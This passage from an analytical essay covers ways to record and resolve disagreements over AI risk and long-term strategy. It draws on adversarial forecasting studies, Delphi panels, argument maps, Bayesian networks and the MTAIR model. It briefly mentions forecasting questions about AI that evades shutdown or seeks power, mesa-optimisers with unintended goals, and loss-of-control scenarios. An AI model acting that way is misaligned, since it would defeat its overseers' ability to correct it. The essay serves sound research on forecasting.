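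How much the gap is expected to narrow also depends on whose forecast of the crux is used. It falls to 20.9 points with Blake's 15% but stays at 22.7 with Yael's 31.5%, because people with consistent forecasts can't expect their own credence to move in a particular direction. If Blake and Yael agreed on how likely the finding was, they could not expect the answer to bring them closer in percentage points. The search for cruxes that close a gap should therefore focus on events to which the two sides give different probabilities.

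The two sides would not converge on a middle forecast either. A "no" would slightly lower the median concerned participant's forecast, while a "yes" would raise the median sceptic's tenfold, but only to 1%. The concerned participants disagreed about whether a "yes" should raise or lower their forecasts. Some thought it would mean that dangerous AI was arriving sooner, and others that evaluators were good enough to catch the danger in time.

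The questions that mattered most to each group were also different. The figures below are each group's median informativeness, as a share of the maximum:

| Question resolving by 2030 | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 1.15% | 0.43% |
| Superforecasters are over 90% confident that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 0.45% | 0.00% |
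| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, gain resources and evade shutdown | 0.90% | 1.35% |
| At least two major powers are formally at war for a year | 0.00% | 2.04% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their probability of catastrophe | 0.00% | 2.43% |

Six questions had no value to the median person in either group. Two of them often come up in arguments about AI risk: whether American economic growth would average 4% a year and whether the government would require testing of AI systems before release.

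### Waiting for one's own side to move

Each group's best question for 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If three of the five alignment researchers halved their estimates, the median concerned participant would drop from 25% to 6%, while the median sceptic wouldn't move. In one pair, the concerned participant would go from 30% to 15% if the researchers halved their estimates and to 33.8% if they didn't, while the sceptic would stay at 0.0000001% either way. Since both think the researchers probably won't change their minds, they should expect to end up further apart.

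The researchers think participants mostly treated their peers' views as evidence, since if careful people change their minds by 2030, something surprising has probably happened. Participants might also want to agree with their friends, and the study couldn't separate the two explanations. One sceptic said his response to the alignment researchers would depend on why they had changed their minds. This suggests that contributors to a shared collection who write "I would change my mind if these people did" should also write what they think would have convinced those people. Otherwise, members of a group could all list one another as cruxes, and nobody would have a reason to change their mind first.

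### Long futures and habits of reasoning

The two groups disagreed less about the distant future. Both expected "powerful AI", which they defined as AI that outperforms humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains of thinking, to arrive by 2100. The median sceptic gave this a 90% chance and the median concerned participant 88%. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Some sceptics expected machines to struggle for a long time with physical work and with the remaining tasks that need people. Others thought society might choose not to deploy powerful AI widely.

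A survey then asked about a broader set of bad outcomes from AI, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a severe fall in human well-being. The groups gave these median probabilities:

| When a bad outcome happens | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Not in the next thousand years | 70% | 60% |

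Over a thousand years, the sceptics put the risk at 30% and the concerned group at 40%. These estimates are surprisingly close for groups that differed by a factor of more than 150 on the original question, although both doubted that anyone can forecast so far ahead.

Rosenberg and colleagues also found disagreements that extended well beyond AI. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and that theories with many steps usually fail. The concerned group gave more weight to theoretical arguments and doubted that past technologies were a useful guide. One participant said the sceptics multiplied together the probabilities of the steps needed for extinction, while the concerned group did the same for survival.

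In an invented example, two people agree that four independent things could go wrong, each with probability 30%. The chance that all four go wrong is 0.3⁴, or about 1%, and the chance that all four go right is 0.7⁴, or 24%. In the remaining 75% of cases, some go wrong and some go right. One person assumes that humanity survives those cases and puts the chance of extinction at 1%. The other assumes that it doesn't and puts the chance at 76%. They agree about each of the four things, so discussing them one at a time would never reveal the disagreement. Their crux is whether humanity can survive a partial failure, which a collection could record as an entry.

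### Why the gap stayed open

The disagreement may lie in worldviews. In support of this reading, the two groups could state each other's arguments but still trusted different evidence and different people. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* discusses a theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann, which says that ideally rational people cannot disagree if they start from the same probabilities and their current beliefs and rationality are common knowledge between them. The 22 participants knew one another's forecasts and still disagreed, perhaps because they started from different probabilities or doubted the other side's reasoning. But "worldview" is a vague diagnosis, and it's easy to apply to any disagreement that nobody has managed to break down further.

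Selection makes the result look stronger than it is. The Institute picked people because they disagreed, and the sceptics had already taken part in one tournament without being persuaded. Their lack of movement is weak evidence of what an undecided researcher would do after 80 hours, but it is still evidence, because people who had never examined the arguments closely might have raised their estimates by a few points once they did.

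The 2030 horizon was short for a question about 2100, but a longer one might not have helped. The participants also forecast whether world economic growth would exceed 15% in any year before 2070. For the concerned group, this question was much more informative than any 2030 question, at 8.93% of the maximum. For the sceptics the figure was 0.02%, and the answer would be expected to widen the disagreement. Across both groups, ten people thought such growth would indicate greater risk, eight thought it would indicate lower risk, and four thought it would make no difference. This one question suggests that later events won't settle a dispute if people disagree about what those events mean.

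Poor definitions clearly distorted some forecasts. When participants spent an hour instead of ten minutes on whether AI would cause two escalating disasters by 2030, the concerned group's median forecast of catastrophe after a "yes" fell from 37% to 17%. Some critics wanted a broader definition of the ultimate question, but broadening it leaves much of the disagreement in place. When the researchers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the two groups' medians were still 1% and 32%. For the full set of bad outcomes before 2100, they were 7.6% and 35%. On this last question, the ratio between the medians is much smaller than for existential catastrophe, but the gap in percentage points is larger. By the logarithmic measure, the broad definition removes about half the disagreement.

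Forecasting Research Institute and colleagues also suggest that a question that would close the gap probably doesn't exist, since people who had such a question would already disagree less. This is partly right, since a sceptic at 0.1% can't expect any question to move her far. But it isn't true in general, because the question about snow would remove most of Ana and Ben's disagreement about the train. The full report has a similar invented example about AI, in which one question removes 99% of the disagreement between someone at 1% and someone at 40%. Such cruxes are therefore possible, although these 22 people didn't find one among 250 ideas.

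The most plausible explanation combines several of these. The groups disagreed about when AI would become overwhelmingly powerful and what to infer from warning signs, and no question resolving by 2030 could provide much evidence on either point.

### How the early forecasts have fared

Most of the study's questions resolve in 2030. The question of whether evaluators will find the dangerous abilities can resolve "yes" at any time, but it can't resolve "no" until the deadline. A tally taken in 2026 would therefore make the more alarmed forecasters look better than they may turn out to be. A "no" would narrow the gap between Blake and Yael, but it can't come before the end of 2030.

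Some questions in the earlier tournament resolved sooner. Superforecasters had expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts in 2030. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores in July 2025. When the Institute reviewed the tournament's early questions that September, it concluded that superforecasters and experts had both underestimated AI progress.

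The experts' forecasts about the Olympiad were closer, which should count slightly in their favour. But the two groups in the follow-up already agreed that powerful AI would probably arrive this century. Fast progress is evidence about how soon the danger might come, and much weaker evidence about whether capable systems would want to harm anyone or could be stopped. The Institute leaves open how much to trust a group's forecasts for 2100 if its forecasts for 2030 prove right.

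### When the two sides can run an experiment

Scientists who take part in adversarial collaborations rarely give up their original theory, but many come away with a more detailed one. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) surveyed scientists who had taken part in them. In about 34% of responses, participants reported that someone's beliefs had changed. In 24% they reported no change, and in 41% they said it was complicated. Some in the last group said the work had clarified when each side's theory holds. These are self-reports, and people who put months into a project have a reason to think it was worthwhile.

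A recent dispute about how people judge crowds went better. People shown a display of faces tend to overestimate the share that belong to a minority. The two camps in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) disagreed about whether people overestimate it even more when that group is also a minority where they live.

Language models extracted and organised the competing claims, helped to identify the central disagreements and drafted possible experiments. The researchers refined these experiments into two preregistered studies, which varied the ethnicity of the minority faces and the ethnic make-up of the participants' communities. Participants overestimated minorities in general, and did so more when the group was also a minority in their own community. After the two camps saw the results, their confidence in the key hypotheses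 converged.

Mellers and colleagues did not compare AI assistance with an ordinary adversarial collaboration, so the models may have added little to the outcome. They could have saved time, or made the process seem fairer because neither camp controlled the summary. The camps' ability to collect new data was probably a more important difference from the AI risk study, whose participants in 2023 had only arguments and one another's forecasts. When a macrostrategy dispute contains a question that researchers could study now, as the trustee's historians can study old institutions, the two sides will probably gain more from designing that study together than from another month of debate.

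### Agreement that comes too easily

A collection can also fail because its contributors agree too readily. Suppose researchers publicly state, one after another, whether a crux matters. Each has looked into it privately and reached a view that has a two in three chance of being right. If the first two both say that it matters, their evidence gives the third odds of 4 to 1 in favour. If her own evidence points the other way, it only halves the odds to 2 to 1. She therefore says that it matters, and so does everyone after her, whatever they found privately.

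Economists call this an information cascade. In this example the group ends up in a wrong cascade 20% of the time, however many people join. If 25 people rated the crux independently, their majority would be wrong only about 4% of the time. Each person in the cascade makes the best use of what they can see, but they stop adding their own evidence to the public record. In *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, Anderson and Holt (1997) ran a similar game with students drawing balls from urns, and cascades formed in most of the rounds where they were possible.

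Estimates on a scale can also converge without becoming more accurate. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues asked 144 students factual questions and let them revise their answers over several rounds. Students who saw other people's answers moved closer together and became more confident, but their collective answer did not improve.

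In a reply the same year, Farrell pointed out that the individual students had become more accurate, even though the group had not. *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds* (Becker, Brackbill and Centola, 2017) found that group estimates improved when everyone had the same number of neighbours to learn from, because people with better answers tended to revise them less. When one central person influenced everybody, the result depended on whether that person was right.

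Small research communities often look more like the second arrangement. A few prominent people write the texts that everyone reads, and newcomers reasonably assume that these people are better informed than themselves. Suppose one researcher puts a claim at 80%, seven colleagues adopt her figure, and two others study the question and arrive at 30%. The ten estimates average 70%, whereas those of the three people who studied the question average 47%. Deferring may be sensible for each of the seven, but it means the collection counts one person's judgement eight times.

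The 2023 study contains a possible sign of this. The concerned participants all agreed on which way nine of the questions would move them, while the sceptics were more divided and more often said that an answer would make no difference. The concerned group may have agreed because they shared good evidence, or because they came largely through one foundation and its wider community. The forecasts alone can't show which explanation is right.

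### Keeping views independent

The simplest remedy is to collect each contributor's credences and reasons before showing her anyone else's. She may then revise her rating, and the site keeps both versions. As the urn example shows, this works because everybody's private evidence reaches the record. The drawback is that first ratings will include mistakes that a glance at a colleague's reasons would have prevented, so the second rating is worth having too.

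The Delphi method turns this into a longer procedure. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, developed it during the Cold War to consult experts without the pressures of a meeting. For a crux, it would run as follows:

1. A coordinator sends the same entry to every member of a panel.
2. Each member replies privately with a credence and reasons.
3. The coordinator circulates the spread of answers and the reasons, without names.
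4. Members revise their answers or explain why they haven't.
5. The coordinator repeats the last two steps until the answers stop changing much, and reports any disagreement that remains.

Anonymity matters most in a field with a few prominent figures, although colleagues may still recognise each other's arguments. The wording of the second round also matters, because a request to reconsider can sound like a request to agree. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025), which tests a similar procedure on AI forecasters, asks them whether the others raised anything new and tells them they have no obligation to update.

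The evidence for Delphi is fairly good on short questions. Rowe and Wright (1999), in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*, found that Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple average of individual answers in twelve studies, less accurate in two and tied in two. Compared with ordinary discussion groups, they were more accurate in five studies, less accurate in one and tied in two. Many of these experiments used students and questions with known answers. On a question about 2300, nobody can check whether a panel converged on the truth or just on its own majority, so the spread of first-round answers deserves as much attention as the final median.

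The remaining remedy is for each contributor to record two credences. The first rests only on the evidence and arguments she has examined herself, and some effective altruists call it an independent impression. The second also takes other people's opinions into account. The trustee might put C1 at 60% on her own reading, but at 45% overall because two historians she respects doubt it. She should use the 45% when she votes. An editor combining many people's views should start from the 60%, since the historians can enter their doubts themselves. Each contributor should also name the people she defers to, so that readers can tell when ten contributors are all relying on the same person.

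This remedy is supported more by reasoning than by experiments. People may not be able to say what they would think if they had never heard a respected colleague's opinion, especially if that colleague taught them the subject. The two figures would probably be rough, but even rough figures would have shown that seven of the ten researchers above were repeating the opinion of an eighth.

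## Linking cruxes into a map

A trustee's credence in C1, that institutions set up this century persist for many centuries, depends on other beliefs, some of which may have their own entries. For example, she might think that the record of old institutions is a fair guide to new ones. If an editor links that belief's entry to C1, anyone who learns something about old institutions can see that C1 may also need revising. The other uses of a map of such links depend mostly on what the links mean.

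### Four meanings of a link

Let S be the claim that institutions founded in earlier centuries mostly persisted. A line on a map that includes S and C1 could mean any of four things:

| Meaning | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| X is part of Y | "How long do courts last?" is part of "How long do institutions last?" | Finding narrower questions |
| X supports Y | S is a reason to believe C1 | Checking an argument |
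| X causes Y | Secure funding helps a new court survive | Predicting what happens if someone changes X |
| X would change my credence in Y | Learning that S is true would take me from 30% to 50% on C1 | Calculating a new credence |

S supports C1 and would change the trustee's credence in it. But S does not cause C1, because the survival of a medieval university does not help a court founded in 2040 stay open.

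Suppose an editor draws an arrow from "donors rescue failing old universities" to S, because rescues help old institutions persist, and another from S to C1, because S is evidence for C1. Rescues would make S weaker evidence for C1, since some old institutions would persist only because donors had stepped in. But someone who follows both arrows will conclude that rescuing old universities makes new institutions last. Software that passes numbers along the arrows would make the same mistake, and it would have no number to pass along an "is part of" link. Each link therefore needs a label for its type, and calculations of what someone should believe should use only the links about credence.

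### Question hierarchies and argument maps

Aird's list of questions for longtermists is a hierarchy, in which every link means "is part of". Hierarchies are easy to build and read. But a question about how societies recovered from past disasters could bear on both C1 and C3 (a risk of extinction above 5%), and a hierarchy has to put it under one of them or repeat it. A hierarchy also doesn't show how the answer to a narrow question should affect the broad one.

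Argument maps use links that mean "supports" or "opposes". *Issues as Elements of Information Systems* (Kunz and Rittel, 1970) proposed an early version for groups working on planning and policy problems. An issue is a question in dispute, a position is a possible answer to it, and arguments support or oppose positions. For the fund, the issue is which project to back, and the positions are A and B. C1 is an argument for B, C3 is an argument for A, and S supports C1. If somebody disputes S, it becomes an issue with its own positions.

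Kialo, a public debate site, has a simpler structure. Users place claims for and against a thesis beneath it, and each claim can have its own pros and cons. Users can also vote on how much a claim affects the one above it, with a single vote covering both its truth and its relevance. A user who is sure of S but thinks it irrelevant to new institutions might therefore give it the same low vote as a user who would find S decisive but thinks it false. A study of old institutions might change the second user's mind but would be of no use to the first.

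A list of pros and cons can also mislead people who are comparing options. C2, a populous future, would appear under both projects with many votes, even if it gives the trustee no reason to prefer one over the other.

### A causal map from thousands of complaints

Levine's *Crowd-Sourcing a System Map to Guide an Advocacy Coalition* describes a causal map he built with Louise Dubé and Sarah Shugars for CivXNow, a coalition that promotes civic education in American schools. They adapted a method from 100Kin10, a network that supports science and mathematics teachers. The coalition needed a strategy that many different organisations would support, and Levine doubted that a committee could write one.

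The team began by asking 6,495 people, about a fifth of them civics teachers, whether the country provides good enough civic education. The 87% who thought it doesn't gave a reason. The team then showed each of them their answer and asked why that was so, repeating this for up to five layers. Toyota's engineers developed this technique, called the 5 Whys, to trace faults to their source. The survey produced more than 12,600 answers.

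The team used text-clustering software and their own judgement to turn these answers into 75 goals, which became the nodes of the map. For example, many people complained that schools neglect civics for science and mathematics, and one resulting goal was for more people to see social studies as equally important. The team kept answers they disagreed with. Complaints about Marxist lecturers and about politicians who profit from testing led to two goals, one to reduce left-wing influence on civics and one to reduce right-wing influence. The team also didn't count how many people had raised each idea, so a large group's concerns could not displace a small group's.

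The team used a second survey of 1,825 people to decide which arrows to draw. Each person saw 15 random pairs of goals and judged whether achieving one would bring about more or less of the other. The team accepted an arrow if at least 90% of a pair's raters, or at least nine of them, thought the effect was positive. About 80% of the possible arrows had some support, and 18% met this threshold.

Levine puts the number of possible arrows at 10,100, but 75 goals allow only 75 × 74 = 5,550, counting both directions. Using the lower figure, about 1,000 arrows passed and each possible arrow had about five raters on average, although some had only three. Arrows with fewer raters can pass the threshold more easily by chance, so some are probably on the map because few people checked them. If raters are evenly split on whether an arrow belongs, a group of three will all say yes one time in eight,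 while nine or more in a group of ten will say yes about one time in a hundred.

The full map was too complicated to guide anyone, so two raters sorted the 75 goals into 14 groups, and the team also drew on groupings by 12 officials from state education agencies. Grouping can create routes that nobody endorsed. For example, if new state funding leads to one kind of teacher training, and a different kind improves lessons on current events, the simplified map will show funding leading to "training" and training leading to better lessons on current events.

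Levine still draws some useful conclusions from the map. Funding had more connections than any other factor, but he suspects this is because people can easily imagine what money would do. The map also shows what might bring in more money, such as including civics in the tests states use to judge schools, and he thinks these are better targets for a campaign. Nearly everything on the map led to students knowing more about civics, but very little led to them taking part in civic life. This may reflect how schools work, or only what the respondents, who were 79% white and 47 years old on average, had noticed. The arrows record opinions about causes, which the team did not test against data.

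An editor of cruxes could use the second survey's method and ask contributors whether learning the answer to one entry would change their credence in another. But the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of entries, and 200 entries have 39,800 possible arrows. At five ratings per arrow and 15 ratings per person, the survey would need more than 13,000 people, so in a small field an editor would have to choose which pairs to ask about.

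### Passing an answer through a network

A probability network, also called a Bayesian network, uses credences to describe how nodes are linked. An arrow runs from each "parent" node to the nodes whose probabilities depend on it, and each node has a table with its probability for every combination of its parents' answers. The arrows can represent causes, but they don't have to. They can't form loops, whereas the arrows in causal maps like Levine's often do. The network also assumes that once someone knows the answers to a node's parents, learning the answers to nodes further back along the arrows doesn't change its probability.

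A small network is enough for the trustee who has less faith in institutions. She values project A at 10 and project B at 4 + 16p, where p is her credence in C1. She thinks S is 50% likely. If S is true she gives C1 a 50% chance, and if it is false she gives it 10%. Her credence in C1 is therefore

P(C1) = 0.50 × 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.10 = 0.30,

and B is worth 4 + 16 × 0.30 = 8.8, so she chooses A. If she learns that S is true, C1 rises to 50% and B to 12, and she switches to B. If she learns that S is false, C1 falls to 10% and B to 5.6, and she stays with A. On average she can expect 0.50 × 12 + 0.50 × 10 = 11, so knowing whether S is true is worth 1 to her. Knowing whether C1 is true was worth 3, but historians can study S now.

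She can also update against the direction of the arrows. If she learned that C1 was true, her credence in S would rise from 50% to 83% (0.25/0.30).

Suppose the collection lists S twice, once as "institutions founded in earlier centuries mostly persisted" and once as "most old institutions are still with us". The trustee learns that both are true and treats them as independent findings. Her odds on C1 start at 3 to 7, and learning S should multiply them by 7/3, making them even. Counting S again multiplies them by another 7/3, giving 7 to 3. She now puts C1 at 70% instead of 50% and values B at 15.2 instead of 12. If A were worth 14, the duplicate entry would lead her to choose B when A is the better project.

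Merging the two entries removes that error, but a subtler version remains when two different findings rely on the same belief. Suppose two studies of old institutions each have an 80% chance of being right about S, whether S is true or false, and their errors are unrelated. If both find that S is true, her credence in S should rise to 94%, which puts C1 at about 48%. More studies of this kind could never take C1 above 50%, because that is her credence in C1 when she is certain of S. If she drew an arrow straight from each study to C1 and treated them as independent, two positive results would put C1 at 55%. If the map instead shows both studies leading to S, and S leading to C1, she can see the 50% limit.

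### Modeling Transformative AI Risks

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR) tried to link the cruxes of a whole debate. David Manheim, Sam Clarke, Aryeh Englander and their collaborators started from Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah's diagram of the main disagreements about advanced AI. In their series of posts, *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)*, they describe the project's aims as mapping how the main hypotheses and cruxes are related and turning the map into software that can take probabilities.

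They built the model in Analytica, a program in which users draw quantities as linked boxes and the software calculates the results. According to the project's summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), the model starts with analogies and general beliefs about AI. It then covers the possible routes to high-level machine intelligence and how capabilities might advance, including whether systems improve themselves and whether progress comes in jumps. Another part covers mesa-optimisers, which are trained systems that themselves search for ways to achieve some objective, which may differ from the one their developers intended. The model then covers how far different kinds of safety research could help, and ends by calculating the likelihood of scenarios in which people lose control.

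The team reviewed a large literature, talked to experts, worked out the structure and built a first version of the software. *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks*, the eighth part of the series, describes getting the numbers as related but distinct work, and asks readers what would be useful and how to proceed. The summary report describes software that "can incorporate probability estimates", not an agreed set of estimates. The project therefore shows that a small team can map the structure of a large debate, but it is much weaker evidence that anyone can supply credences good enough to calculate with.

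A successor project, Meyer's master's thesis *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2025), presents a system to automate this work by extracting probability networks from written arguments. Its preface credits the original team with showing that formal modelling was possible, "even if arduously manual". Automation should help with finding claims and links. Probabilities are harder to extract, because an author who gives three reasons for a conclusion hardly ever gives the eight conditional probabilities a full table needs, and software would have to guess the missing ones.

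Researchers in the wider field are also still working out their methods. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a paper from a workshop, discusses Bayesian networks among other approaches to modelling catastrophic misuse and loss of control. It sets out open questions and how they depend on one another, but doesn't offer a complete quantitative model of any threat.

### What a full network costs

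If a node has n yes-or-no parents, its table needs 2ⁿ conditional forecasts, one for each combination of answers. A node with two parents needs 4 forecasts, one with four parents needs 16, and one with ten needs 1,024. At twenty minutes each, 1,024 forecasts would take one person about 341 hours. Many of them would also concern combinations that nobody has thought about, such as seven particular cruxes being true and the other three false.

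Smaller tables take less work to fill in. If each of 20 entries has at most two parents, the whole network needs at most 80 numbers. An editor can stay within that limit by leaving out links that would move a credence by only a percentage point or two. But weak links can add up. If ten independent pieces of evidence each multiply the odds on C1 by only 1.2, their combined effect is to multiply the odds by about 6.2, which would raise the trustee's credence from 30% to 73%. Weak links are safer to drop if they mostly repeat one another or point in different directions.

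Conditional trees are another shortcut. McCaslin and colleagues describe theirs as simplified Bayesian networks, and their interviewees learned the basics in about ten minutes. Following one path through three events takes three conditional forecasts instead of the eight needed for every combination, but it leaves out every future in which the second event happens and the first doesn't. The interviewers also made the task easier by not requiring the links to be causal.

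A few scenarios can also replace the full table. The fund could ask for credences in two or three futures it considers likely and group everything else under "other". This works if the trustees also say how likely "other" is, since otherwise they can't check whether their conditional forecasts fit their overall credence.

When the parents are separate ways of bringing about the same result, another shortcut is what statisticians call a noisy-OR. Suppose a court is hit by war, bankruptcy and political capture, which have a 30%, 20% and 10% chance of destroying it, respectively. If they act independently, the court's chance of collapse is 1 − 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.90, or about 50%. This method needs only three probabilities, while a full table would need eight, one for each combination of dangers present or absent. However, it ignores interactions between the dangers, such as bankruptcy being more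 likely to destroy a court during a war.

Even a network that is practical to build may be less accurate than a direct guess. When Jakub Krys, who has run workshops to gather estimates for AI risk models, was asked by a commenter whether it would be better to ask experts directly about the annual risk, he replied that experts had told his team they found narrower questions easier. But he treats the reliability of combining the individual estimates into a final result as a separate question. Small errors can compound. If a conclusion needs five independent steps, each with a true probability of 80%, it has a 33% chance, but someone who puts each step at 88% will get 53%. It is therefore worth also asking people for their final credence directly, and looking for the reason if it differs from the calculated figure.

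People may also disagree about which arrows to draw. According to *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization*, experts on emerging technologies and their effects on society disagree about basic causal mechanisms as well as probabilities. The post suggests using conditional forecasts to put numbers on people's vague models. Averaging those numbers across people who draw different arrows would hide the disagreement, so a shared map should record who endorses each link, just as it records who gave each rating.

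### How separate answers combine

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports ratings for each crux separately. The researchers say they don't know how correlated the questions are, so they don't know how people would update on different combinations of answers in 2030. They presume the questions are not independent. For example, a world in which evaluators find power-seeking traits in AI is more likely to be one in which AI can write and deploy other AI systems by itself. Readers therefore can't add up the informativeness of the listed cruxes to find out how much the participants will learn by 2030.

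McCaslin and colleagues did ask about combinations, but only for four questions, which covered AI systems shutting people out of ordinary life, extinction-level pathogens, a million deaths caused by AI, and developers shutting down a power-seeking AI. Seven superforecasters gave a probability to each of the 16 possible combinations of answers, making sure that these added up to 100%, and then gave the probability of extinction if that combination happened. The spreadsheet showed them the overall probability of extinction that their answers implied.

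On average, their answers implied a 0.94% probability of extinction. If all four events happened, it would be 10.7 times as high, or about 10%. If none happened, it would be 0.3 times as high. If the pathogen question and the question about a million deaths both resolved "yes", regardless of the other two, it would be 6.6 times as high, or 6.21%.

The earlier ratings, for which the superforecasters considered each question separately, would have given a very different result. The average increases were 13.4-fold for the exclusion question, 1.9-fold for pathogens, 23.2-fold for a million deaths and 2.4-fold for the power-seeking AI. Their product is about 1,400, which would raise the probability of extinction from 0.94% to an impossible figure above 1,000%. Multiplying only the increases for pathogens and deaths would still give a 44-fold increase instead of 6.6-fold.

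Overlap between the questions may explain part of the difference, since if AI has killed a million people, people already have good reason to worry about power-seeking AI. The averaging explains part of it too. For the separate ratings, the researchers averaged the proportional increases, so one person who multiplied a tiny probability by 100 could dominate the result. For the combinations, they averaged the probabilities themselves. The two surveys were also months apart. Seven people's answers can't establish how correlated these events are, but they show how badly wrong a map could be if it were built by multiplying ratings that people gave one at a time.

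The researchers gave this survey only to the superforecasters because it was so demanding. Their diagram of the worried experts' views puts three questions side by side without showing how they combine. An editor with a limited budget could similarly ask for every combination of the three or four most important cruxes and leave the rest unconnected.

### Maps without numbers

Harrison Durland thought a shared map should start with concepts and arguments, leaving out most numbers but allowing estimates to be added later. His *Research + Reality Graphing to Support AI Policy (and more)* describes one or two months' work on a platform where researchers could graph policy proposals, claims, research questions and "reality variables", meaning features of the world that affect whether a policy works. The platform was similar to his earlier idea of epistemic mapping, but more focused on policy.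 Durland supported MTAIR, but worried that a project focused on quantities would not attract enough contributors and users.

In one of Durland's examples, a researcher who studies American rules on interpretability (making the workings of AI systems understandable) needs to know about competition with China. The researcher would read a review or two and then browse a graph of the arguments, replies and open questions that earlier researchers had found, instead of searching several literatures. Durland thought this could plausibly save more than half the time of a literature review. Policymakers who didn't want to look at a network could start from a question such as "should I support these regulations?" and open only the branches they needed. He suggested that about 20 junior researchers and interns could maintain the graph as a "librarian corps".

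The prototype used ORA-Lite, a free network program from Carnegie Mellon University that didn't seem to let people edit together in real time. Durland called the prototype unpolished, with inconsistent types of node, varying levels of detail and many links he had not yet defined. The Long-Term Future Fund rejected his grant application, and he froze the project. One commenter was sorry he was stopping and hoped he would give feedback on similar projects. Another congratulated him on stopping, because tools for representing knowledge had taken up many years of brilliant people's lives, "usually with marginal results". A rejected grant and two comments are weak evidence about whether the idea would have worked. The undefined links were a more serious problem, since he could not have added estimates later without first deciding what each link meant.

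Some evidence suggests that diagrams help people understand arguments. Dwyer, Hogan and Stewart (2013), in *An examination of the effects of argument mapping on students' memory and comprehension performance*, found that students who read or drew argument maps recalled more of an argument immediately afterwards than students who studied it as text. Cullen, Fan and colleagues (2018), in *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding*, found that first-year university students who learned to diagram arguments in a seminar course improved more than a comparison group on logical reasoning questions from the American law school admission test. The researchers did not assign students to the groups at random, and the course involved a great deal of practice and feedback, so the diagrams may explain only part of the improvement.

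Students in both studies worked on fairly short arguments. A map of a research field with several hundred nodes is harder to read, as Levine's team found when they had to reduce their 75 goals to 14. Small, labelled maps without numbers are probably most useful for showing which claims lack a reply, where two people's reasoning diverges, and which beliefs several conclusions share. In the fund's case, a map would show that both studies of old institutions lead to S, so the trustee could see that she shouldn't count them as independent evidence for C1. The map can't show whether learning S would change her vote, because that depends on her credences in C1 with and without S and the values she gives to the two projects.

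Durland's estimate of the time saved would be fairly easy to test. An editor could split researchers into two equal groups, give one a map of an unfamiliar debate and the other a conventional review, then compare how long each group takes to list the main arguments and how many it misses.

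## From a map to research priorities

The trustee with less faith in institutions would gain 3 units from learning whether institutions last (C1), and 1.68 from learning whether the risk of extinction is above 5% (C3). C1 seems the better question to study based on these decision values, but they are calculated on the assumption that a study would find the answer.

### The most important crux may not come first

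Suppose the fund can afford one study. For the same price, it could commission work on C1 with a one in ten chance of settling the question, or work on C3 with a three in ten chance. The study of C1 has an expected gain of 0.10 × 3 = 0.30, and the study of C3 has one of 0.30 × 1.68 = 0.50. The fund should start with C3, even though C1 matters more to the decision. When costs differ, the rule is

Priority = decision value × chance of settling the crux / cost.

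The study of C3 would lose its lead if it cost more than 1.68 times as much as the other.

A map of linked cruxes adds more candidates for research. Settling S, the claim that institutions founded in earlier centuries mostly persisted, was worth only 1 to this trustee. But if a study at the same price had a 60% chance of settling S, it would be worth 0.60, more than either of the other studies.

The rule assumes that a study either settles the crux or provides no evidence about it. Most studies fall in between, and for those the fund should calculate the value of the likely results directly, as with the historians' report. The rule also assumes that the answer arrives before the vote and that nobody else would have found it by then.

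The value of 0.30 also rests on a less obvious assumption, that the study is equally likely to succeed whether or not institutions last. Suppose instead that it could only prove that they last (C1), and still had a 10% chance overall of doing so. Every success would then make the trustee switch from A, worth 10, to B, worth 20, so the study would be worth 0.10 × 10 = 1. If it could only prove that institutions don't last, every success would confirm the choice she was going to make anyway. A failure would raise her credence in C1 from 30% to 33%, still too low to make her switch, so the study would be worth nothing.

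The combined gain from several studies may also differ from the sum of their separate gains. Once she knows whether institutions last, C3 no longer affects her vote, because at either level of risk B beats A if they last and A beats B if they don't. If her beliefs about C1 and C3 are independent, paying for both studies is worth about 0.75, not 0.80.

The chance of success is usually the hardest number to estimate. If the study of C1 had a 17% chance instead of 10%, it would rank first. Few people can tell these two chances apart before a study begins, so a narrow lead in the ranking means little.

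### Arel's primary and secondary cruxes

Arel would sort cruxes by whether getting them right takes care of the others. In *If we get primary cruxes right, secondary cruxes will be solved automatically*, he uses "crux" in his broad sense of a factor that determines much of the future's value. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Some cruxes are primary, meaning that if humanity gets all of them right, it will be able to get the rest right too.
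2. The rest are secondary. People can do nothing about them now and still get them right later, as long as they get the primary ones right.
3. At the highest level, there are two primary cruxes. One is avoiding existential catastrophes, which are events that drastically reduce humanity's long-term potential, such as extinction or a permanent global dictatorship. The other is reaching "deep reflection", in which humanity has thought through all the cruxes, has found the strategy with the highest expected value and is likely to act on it.
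4. If humanity keeps its potential, works out how to use it and is likely to act on the answer, it will probably achieve that potential.
5. Anyone who thoroughly understood a "sufficient set" of primary cruxes would therefore have solved macrostrategy.

Below the top level, Arel thinks several sets might be sufficient. For example, slowing down AI might prevent an AI catastrophe, but so might using AI of roughly human ability to keep slightly more capable systems under control. He doubts that any primary crux is strictly necessary, except perhaps avoiding existential catastrophe. He also concedes that no plan is certain to work, so a sufficient set may be a useful fiction to aim for.

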